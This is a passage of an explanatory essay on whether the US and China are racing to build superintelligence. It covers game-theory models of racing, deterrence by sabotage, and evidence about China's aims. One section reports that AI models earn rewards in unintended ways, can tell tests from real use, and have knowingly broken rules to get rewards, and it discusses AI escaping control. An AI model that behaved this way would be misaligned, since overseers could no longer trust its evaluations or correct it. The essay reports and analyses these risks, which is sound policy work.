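Other writers think the race is obvious. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Even if American lobbyists exaggerated the second race at first, it could be real by now, since the critics themselves argue that believing in a race can create one.

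Chinese companies compete hard, but Graylin says they are mostly trying to survive against each other. ByteDance, for example, is competing for Chinese users with its chatbot, Doubao, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Graylin argues that Chinese labs release open models for ordinary business reasons, such as attracting researchers or cloud customers, and that the government knew little about DeepSeek's work before the company became famous. But he also says the state can direct these companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake. It recently pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

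China's leaders also use the language of rivalry. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the Party's main newspaper. Abiri treats such statements as a Chinese version of the arms race story. They are evidence that great-power competition in AI is not a purely Western idea, but not that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence.

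Military competition is real too. Pascal and Hwang, who rejected the term "arms race", wrote of China's "aggressive pursuit of AI for military use". Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. An army that ignored these weapons would be taking a serious risk. The term "arms race" fits this competition fairly well, but it is misleading when a lobbyist uses it to argue against a safety test for a chatbot.

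The lobbyists' motives do not make their warnings false. The critics' case also suits particular interests. Nvidia sells more chips if US officials worry less about China, and the Chinese government would like the world to blame the rivalry on the United States. The motives on each side are a good reason to check its claims more carefully, especially claims about secret programmes, but they cannot show whether the claims are true.

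## The case that a race would endanger its winner too

Some critics call the race a fiction. Others are harder for believers in the race to dismiss, because they accept much of what Aschenbrenner believes, at least for the sake of argument: superintelligence may come soon, it could give one country a decisive advantage, and a hostile government might get it first. They still think racing is a mistake, because the haste needed to win would endanger the winner too.

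### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by skipping precautions.

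The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, and all n teams start with the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se to the team, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team keeps lowering its safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 −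 μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

For two bitter enemies, with e and μ both equal to 1, this means a 50 percent chance of disaster. Neither team gains an advantage, because both have cut safety by the same amount and the abler team still wins, as it would have if both had taken every precaution. But each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. These are the results when μ is 1:

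| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, unless the risk is already zero. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, if μ is 8 and e is 1, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 1.6 percent with five. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

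The danger is lowest when no team knows its own ability or anyone else's. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risk. When everyone's ability is public, the leader has to worry about the team in second place. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who wanted a large lead so that the United States could be careful without falling behind. But the model assigns ability at random, and a team cannot work to increase its lead, so the model can't show whether a country that races to get ahead will end up safer.

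The risk also depends on how much safety precautions slow developers. If the slowdown is only 1 or 2 percent, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, μ is large and the risk is close to zero. But that estimate covers the rules people have proposed so far, and nobody knows whether those rules would make a superintelligence safe.

### When a country would choose to race

The teams in this model have to race, but a simple game with invented numbers shows when a country would choose to race. In the game, winning alone is worth 10 to a country, restraint by both sides is worth 6 to each, losing is worth −5, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to both.

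If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Each country's expected payoff is then 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 2.5, or −4.25. If only one races, and it causes a catastrophe with probability p, its expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, and that of the country that held back is −5 − 15p.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
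| **The US holds back** | Both: 6 | US: −5 − 15p; China: 10 − 30p |
| **The US races** | US: 10 − 30p; China: −5 − 15p | Both: −4.25 |

If China races, the United States should race too, since −4.25 is better than −5 or less. If China holds back, the United States gains by racing only if 10 − 30p is more than 6, or p is below about 13 percent.

Below that level, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −4.25 instead of the 6 each would get if both held back. Above it, the game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. With a 20 percent risk, for example, a lone racer can expect only 4, so neither country wants to race if it expects the other to hold back.

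A country in a trust dilemma can be better off holding back even if it isn't certain that its rival will. If p is 20 percent, holding back is the better choice as long as the rival is at least 65 percent likely to do the same. If p is 30 percent, a 51 percent chance is enough. If p is 14 percent, just above the threshold, the rival must be at least 93 percent likely to hold back, so the countries could easily end up racing anyway.

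The 13 percent threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, but a worse loss does raise how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back. At a 20 percent risk, it would need to be 65 percent sure if losing is worth −5, and 80 percent sure if losing is worth −15. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a good reason to demand strong assurances, but not to race against a China that is holding back.

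*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes the same argument but assigns restraint a value of zero, so the threshold depends only on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk from AI at 10 percent or more. One reader objected that leaders might care less about humanity than about their own lives, which a superintelligence could greatly extend.

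### Why theorists disagree about the game

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The papers differ mainly in what they mean by restraint and what they assume about the risk.

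Katzke and Futerman mean that neither country builds superintelligence, so neither can lose. They also think the danger grows with the advantage a country could gain. If an AI powerful enough to defeat every army escaped control, nobody could stop it. It would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave its makers very little time to learn how to control it. So anyone who expects a decisive advantage should also expect p to be high.

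Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI. Each can work at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. Even if both are careful, one will come second, which makes restraint less attractive. In the worked game, restraint would then be worth 2.5, the average of the payoffs for winning and losing, and the threshold would rise from 13 to 25 percent.

In their own model, the first country to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country races, the careful one still has a chance x of coming first. If either races, both lose c because of the added danger. Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain before subtracting c is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2. If c is above 2, it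 is a coordination game, in which mutual racing and mutual caution are both stable.

Despite the paper's title, Abraham and colleagues found that either game is possible. They did not estimate c, so their result is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's view that the danger is very high.

But they assumed that both countries agree on the risks, which is doubtful. In the worked game, Washington might think a lone racer has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while Beijing thinks the chance is 5 percent. Beijing would then race whatever Washington did, and Washington would race because it expected this, so the less worried government would decide the outcome for both.

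Countries can also change their minds as AI develops. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Caution gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches, unless the danger outweighs the advantage of getting there first. Root (2026) reaches more pessimistic conclusions in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND. In his models, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation might become possible when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes control.

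Countries may still race even if racing becomes more dangerous for both sides. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) started with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They lowered mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, but racing was still the better choice whatever the rival did. They then lowered racing alone to 3, because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. Racing and restraint are then equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against one that races, so a country with any doubts about its rival would still race. For restraint to be clearly better, there must be further benefits from cooperation or a way to deter the rival.

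### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for a country that races to superintelligence: a rival could overtake it, the competition could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI.

A rival could overtake the United States by stealing its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the top level protects a company against the most capable states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal American research, it will keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. These aren't the only possibilities, because China might steal enough to stay close without catching up. But better security could still make the race more dangerous by giving China more reason to attack.

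They think the United States could avoid the risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- **China does not understand what superintelligence could do.** But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **China does not know how far the Americans have got.** This is unlikely, because a project of this size needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity.
- **China expects to win.** Then the race is close, and neither side has time to be careful.

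A war could also start by mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, so each side might think it is stronger. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Faster warfare would leave leaders less time to think, and a country falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

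Attacking a nuclear power would be extraordinarily risky, but the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes this more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

The danger of losing control comes from the way developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for good behaviour, but the reward only roughly measures what they want, and models often earn it in unintended ways. Developers also can't see why a model behaves well. It may have learned the goals they intended, or other goals that produce the same behaviour in training. Tests are imperfect because frontier models can often distinguish them from real use.

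Rendall and colleagues cite incident reports from 2026, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. Such incidents don't show how likely a superintelligence would be to take over. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, thought it was hard to be very confident either that such AI was a large threat to humanity's survival or that it was no threat.

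Racing adds to this danger by reducing the time for research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much of safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous. The results are of little use to a developer who would fall too far behind by stopping when a model fails the test.

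People who favour racing reply that researchers learn more from stronger models and can use them as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. This is a strong argument about technical research, but people also need time to pass laws, negotiate with rivals and work out how to keep AI away from criminals, and better models can speed up only some of that work.

Governments might knowingly accept a high risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the worked game, a country would race alone at a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton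 set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think countries can stop a rival's bid for dominance without winning the race themselves. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, the former head of Scale AI, had warned Congress about losing to China. They propose that each country threaten to sabotage any project that could give a rival control of the world or escape the rival's control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate.

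A country would begin by spying on the rival's project. If it saw a serious threat, it could secretly interfere with model training, then move to open cyberattacks, and in the worst case bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be very hard to protect. Spies and hackers could still get into a data centre built deep underground, which can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

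They believe this standoff is already the default but that governments must keep it stable. They recommend that each side make clear what it would attack and how it would escalate, so that the other does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want countries to build large data centres far from cities, and to let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks one that only runs ordinary services. Finally, they say countries should agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

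In theory, sabotage can deter a country even if it often fails. In the worked game, a lone racer with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe has an expected payoff of 8.5, compared with 6 for mutual restraint. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, a 30 percent chance of success is enough to make racing the worse choice. This ignores the damage from any war that follows, which would deter the racer further but also make the rival less willing to carry out the sabotage.

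In practice, sabotage may not do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely managed very destructive cyberattacks in wartime. A well-funded AI project would have tight security and could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses. Progress also comes from better methods and chips, which a country can't destroy by attacking one data centre. As these improve, developers will eventually be able to build dangerous AI without huge data centres, so sabotage can probably only delay it.

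If hacking fails, the threat depends on missiles. A country might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a superintelligence there, and the rival might respond with nuclear weapons. The standoff also works only if leaders on both sides know it exists. A government that regards AI as ordinary software won't expect anyone to attack its data centres, and might treat an attack as the start of a war.

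The comparison with nuclear deterrence has another weakness. A nuclear attacker can expect its own cities to be destroyed, while a country racing for the lead in AI can expect to lose only its AI project, so the racing country has more reason to take the chance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is riskier. Sabotage looks most useful as a last resort, when a government has strong evidence that a rival is close to a decisive advantage or a catastrophe.

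### If the rival cheats

People who favour racing reply that if the United States holds back and China secretly carries on, China wins. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes, wrote that "there is no pause button" and that any treaty would be almost impossible to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues share some of these doubts. They expect voluntary pauses to fail because armies want the abilities that a pause would forbid, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work.

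The reply is correct if the rival is certain to race. In the worked game, a country that holds back while its rival races always does worse than one that races too. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a government that fears extinction should build superintelligence. The government thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own.

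However, China's choice may depend on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what, because they think no government is in that situation. A country has more reason to race if its rival is racing than if its rival holds back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to below 10 percent would make restraint the safer choice, even if some risk of cheating remained.

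Cheating is also less tempting when it endangers the cheater. If a lone racer has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a Chinese government that understood this would have no reason to break an agreement it expected the Americans to keep. If the risk is 5 percent, it would have a strong reason to cheat, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. The racer's reply is therefore strongest if superintelligence is fairly easy to control.

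Some precautions don't require trust. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share what it learns about controlling AI, since no country benefits when a rival's AI escapes. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should make itself better able to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, including new weapons in its adversaries' hands, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

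## Whether China is racing to build general AI

The case for holding back depends on how likely China is to do the same. Specialists disagree about what China is aiming for, partly because its government, companies and scientists want different things.

### China's own account

President Xi Jinping gave the fullest official statement in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) described AI as a new engine of economic growth that would modernise old industries and create new ones. He also stressed security, as Chinese officials usually do, comparing AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that countries need laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to keep it under human control.

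Xi also said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and said China would help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. He never mentioned AGI or superintelligence, and mentioned the United States only as the place where scholars first proposed the idea of AI. But he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls.

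Chinese scholars criticise American policy more directly. Xiao Qian, a vice-dean at Tsinghua University, describes two competing visions in CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an article for the state newspaper China Daily. In one, AI is a strategic asset, and export controls and alliances determine who gets it. In the other, which Xiao attributes to China, it is a global public good. Xiao thinks people should judge AI partly by whether it narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, and calls the question of who is winning the race "increasingly incomplete".

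In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, the *Qiushi* article that warned of an "intelligence explosion", Qing (2026) also accuses "individual countries" of turning AI into a security issue, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing says this has reduced trust between the major powers and made it harder for them to cooperate on military AI.

These statements deserve as much suspicion as American ones. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Kendra Schaefer writes that the popularity of China's open models gives the country a rare chance to make others dependent on Chinese technology. David Sacks similarly wants other countries to depend on American technology. Johanna Costigan, writing in the same collection as Schaefer, doubts that Beijing's respect for other cultures would extend to Taiwan,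 which is building its own language model to rely less on Chinese ones.

Chinese writers also track who is ahead in AI. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay for a Beijing reading society, describes Washington as using the $500 billion Stargate project to cement its advantage. But Zhou also writes that every major country sees AI as a way to seize the high ground of future development, and notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking, ahead of one of Anthropic's models. China's official position that no country should dominate AI is compatible with wanting to be ahead.

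### What the government wants

"The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI," Chan told Congress in April 2026. He thinks they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to make many industries more productive. Chan also wrote the Brookings article on China's "multiple AI races", so his testimony and the article reflect one person's opinion, but others share it. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a race between the United States and China "powerful, yet misleading" and argues that only American companies are racing.

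The best evidence that China is not racing to build general AI (AGI) is the emphasis in its plans on putting AI to use across the economy. Chinese planners also favour robots and driverless vehicles, where China's manufacturers give it an advantage. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the planners left the new Five-Year Plan's line about exploring general AI out of the plan's summary. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but have not made it the centre of their plans.

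The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest case for the opposite view. It argues that AGI has gradually become an explicit policy goal since 2017, and that Beijing believes wide use of AI and frontier research support each other. It quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

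But Xi was talking about AI in general. The passages Jamestown quotes from AI Plus concern agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, and none contains the term AGI. Jamestown treats support for powerful general models as support for AGI, but by that standard most governments with an AI policy would count as pursuing AGI.

Local governments in China have openly used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025.

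Some other local programmes look more like ordinary efforts to attract business. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 teams. Some winners could get large subsidies if they set up in the province. Inner Mongolia, which has many data centres, held a similar contest and opened a centre for combining general AI with industry. Beijing's programme is better evidence of a serious interest in AGI because it funds basic research.

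Chan describes China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like". In the new Five-Year Plan, officials call for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on semiconductors. So the government is willing to mobilise the country for a technology it considers vital, but so far it has done this for chips rather than AGI. Those chips could later support an AGI project, but China also needs them for ordinary AI services, cars and weapons.

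### What the Chinese term means

Some of this disagreement is about translation. The Ideas Letter and Transformer both argue that the Chinese term for AGI sounds less momentous than the English one, because *tongyong* ("general") suggests something in widespread use.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told The Diplomat that the Chinese term for general AI means the same thing as "AGI", and that the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for that concept. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often adding "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

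Hannas and Chang have the better evidence, since they looked at how people use the term. The new Five-Year Plan also supports them because it lists AGI separately from "general-purpose large models", so the term presumably refers to something more than a versatile chatbot. Qian thinks readers could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI in 2017, but not in 2026.

Still, people can use the term AGI without much ambition to build it. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as "all about bubbles". AGI is partly a business buzzword in China, so its appearance in the name of a provincial competition is weak evidence of what the entrants are building.

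### What the companies want

Several leading companies say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality", and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it is betting on three routes: mathematics and coding, models that handle images and sound as well as text, and language itself. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

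Executives have commercial reasons to promote AGI. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), described his path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company's stock market listing. Other business leaders play AGI down. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China concentrates on practical problems of development while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions.

Companies' actions are more informative. Many American researchers expect AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successor. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that collects records of AI agents using tools and feeds them back into training. The institute said the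 system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement.

Qian does not think Chinese labs are hiding anything. Automating programming is useful whether or not a company believes in AGI, so a Chinese lab can follow much the same path as an American one without announcing a race. People who search speeches for American terms will therefore underestimate some labs.

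Chinese lab leaders have since become more open about self-improvement, which Tencent's chief AI scientist calls "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. This matters because a company that expects AGI to be a better product will compete hard for it but has no reason to think coming second would be a national disaster.

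### Researchers and the Wuhan experiment

Many senior Chinese scientists want AGI but expect to reach it more slowly than American labs do. They believe intelligence needs a body, or at least a realistic environment to act in. In the approach Zhang Peng describes, a model first learns to understand language and images and to predict how the world will respond to an action. Engineers then connect it to a robot, and the model learns from any difference between its predictions and what happens when the robot acts. This feedback takes longer to get than the results of testing new code, which a program can do in seconds.

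*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt to apply similar ideas to a whole city. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring general AI to Wuhan's industry. The next year a group led by Peking University founded an institute there to build a "large-scale social simulator".

The simulator is a virtual society with millions of artificial inhabitants. Its developers combine data on individuals, groups and public services, then let the inhabitants interact so that officials can see how a policy might work out. The developers also want it to warn of problems early and monitor how people move around the city. Hannas and colleagues say the AI is supposed to become more intelligent by learning from the society it helps to manage. Its developers build in values from the start, partly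 to protect the Communist Party's priorities.

If this works, China could reach general AI by a route that few Americans are watching, and the system would learn partly through surveillance. But most of what Hannas and colleagues report about the simulator comes from its developers and the Chinese press, which describe what the developers hope for. There is little independent evidence of what the simulator can do.

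Hannas and colleagues also say that China and the United States are racing to AGI, and attribute this goal to China's "national government" as well as its companies. The endnote for that sentence quotes DeepSeek's description of itself and refers to CSET's earlier work on Chinese institutions that do AGI research, but cites no government document.

Hannas and colleagues give better evidence elsewhere in their report, where they cite the 2025 funding guide of China's main science foundation. The guide includes AGI research, with sections on humanlike learning and on simulations with many agents. They take the section on simulations as confirmation that the state backs Wuhan's social simulator, though the passage they quote does not mention Wuhan. The guide shows that the state funds AGI research, but this doesn't establish that China is racing to build AGI, because governments fund many kinds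 of research without racing to finish them.

Wuhan also has too little computing power to be a likely centre for a crash programme. Officials expected the city's total capacity to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, the most of any Chinese city. If that figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, it is roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. American companies are filling data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Chan. The Wuhan researchers would reply that their approach needs only "small data" for "big tasks". They may be right, but the strongest models so far have come from using enormous amounts of both data and computing power.

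These scientists have some influence on the government. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session where Xi spoke of winning the advantage. Qian notes that the research fields in the new Five-Year Plan closely match those Chinese AI scientists had been promoting. She sees AGI in China as a movement that started with scientists and companies and is gradually reaching the top leadership.

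### Superintelligence in official statements

Chinese official media began to discuss superintelligence more openly in 2026. In January the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why the whole world was watching superintelligence. The newspaper chose Zeng Yi, who studies the risks and runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, for the conversation.

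In his July speech, Xi made his first known public reference to losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in the DigiChina collection, says it is still unclear whether he shares Western researchers' fear that an AI might pursue goals of its own. When Chinese officials say AI must be "controllable", they can mean that it must be under human control, politically obedient, secure against hackers or free of foreign technology.

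In September the US government used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its account of Xi's visit to Washington. When asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added only that AI was still advancing and that the two sides could talk more. This polite answer does not commit China to building superintelligence.

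The same month, AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. Qing's article followed in November. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called its warning about human survival the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Qiushi's follow-up, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), called for safety limits that nobody may cross, but also for room for industry to experiment.

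These statements treat superintelligence as a danger to manage, which is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against a state-led race to build it. Dario Amodei, for example, has warned about the dangers of powerful AI for years while building it as fast as his competitors.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

A country can seem uninterested in racing when it lacks the means. Chan says Chinese labs work hard on efficiency largely out of necessity. They use designs that activate only part of a model for each word, and they store numbers less precisely to save memory. American labs use these techniques too but depend on them less.

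The chip shortage may also influence what people believe about AGI. Qian suggests that Chinese companies have an incentive to favour theories in which robots and factories matter more than compute, because China is strong in robotics and manufacturing. Americans have the opposite incentive. If China had more chips, some of its researchers might become less convinced that intelligence needs a body.

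Chinese officials also write for several audiences. Costigan thinks Xi's remarks about respecting every civilisation were meant for developing countries, not for Washington. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, points out that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreigners that they take safety seriously, though she leaves open whether they are sincere.

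Within China, scientists write for the officials who fund them. According to Qian, state-backed labs use AI Plus to justify research aimed at AGI, and academics publish reports on how AGI could help manufacturing or public administration. A proposal that appears to be about factories may therefore fund AGI research. The reverse is also possible, since a provincial "AGI" competition may be about factories.

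Censorship makes it harder still to know what people think. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang 2026, Lawfare) cites a KPMG survey in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Many Chinese people probably do like AI, but they rarely hear the case against it from independent organisations, because the government has shut most of them down.

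Wang's main example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua. In 2019 Lao criticised plans for facial recognition in Beijing's subway. More recently she warned that a proposed national internet ID would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her.

Lao's case shows why silence is poor evidence of agreement. A scientist who thinks AGI would be a catastrophe has good reason to be careful in public, and so does one who thinks the Party is foolish not to pursue it faster. But Lao was objecting to surveillance, so her case doesn't show that the government silences people who oppose AGI. Chinese people can also complain about some effects of AI, such as fraud and job losses.

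Company founders are also careful about what they say in public, and one who hoped to transform civilisation would be unwise to say so before the Party did. Wang notes that Liang Wenfeng rarely gives interviews, and that the head of the robot maker Unitree always says the company builds humanoids because they make money. Executives saw what happened to Jack Ma. More recently, the government barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the company, and it later blocked the deal.

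### Unwilling or unable?

Because China has less compute than the United States, the share it uses to develop frontier models is better evidence of its aims than the total amount. Suppose an American lab has 100,000 chips and a Chinese lab has 10,000, and each uses half of them to develop its next model. The American lab is using ten times as many chips, but both labs are giving frontier models the same priority. If the Chinese lab used most of its chips to serve customers when it didn't have to, that would suggest it cared more about adoption than about AGI.

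Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia chips are the best available evidence that it is not in a hurry to build AGI. A government that expected AGI within two years and was determined to get there first would have bought every chip it could. Beijing may still be interested in AGI, because a government preparing for a 15-year contest would also want its own chip industry. The limits don't show how much Chinese labs want AGI, since Beijing made the decision.

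If Chinese chipmakers catch up, the clearest test of whether China wants to race will be how Beijing allocates the new chips. If it keeps spreading compute among provinces and industries, it probably never wanted to race, but giving most of the new chips to one or two labs for enormous training runs would mean the chip shortage had been holding it back.

Another sign would be whether China lets a company give away a model that is clearly the best in the world, which a government seeking a decisive advantage would not do. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which helped its reputation and gave the leading American labs little they didn't already have. Arcesati mentions reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models, but she can't tell whether officials are worried about safety or about losing valuable technology. Restrictions on all strong models would fit either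 explanation. If officials kept the best models secret while urging the labs to build stronger ones as fast as possible, a race would be the more likely reason.

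## Whether surveillance and censorship hold back Chinese AI

Economists who studied thousands of Chinese facial recognition companies found that police contracts helped the companies develop products for other customers too. This is evidence against the view that a surveillance state cannot lead in AI because police demand diverts its engineers. People who hold this view also expect censorship to weaken China's language models. The evidence on that is newer and less direct, but it suggests that censorship makes the models unreliable on politics and recent history while doing little harm to their mathematics or programming.

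### Protests, police contracts and new software

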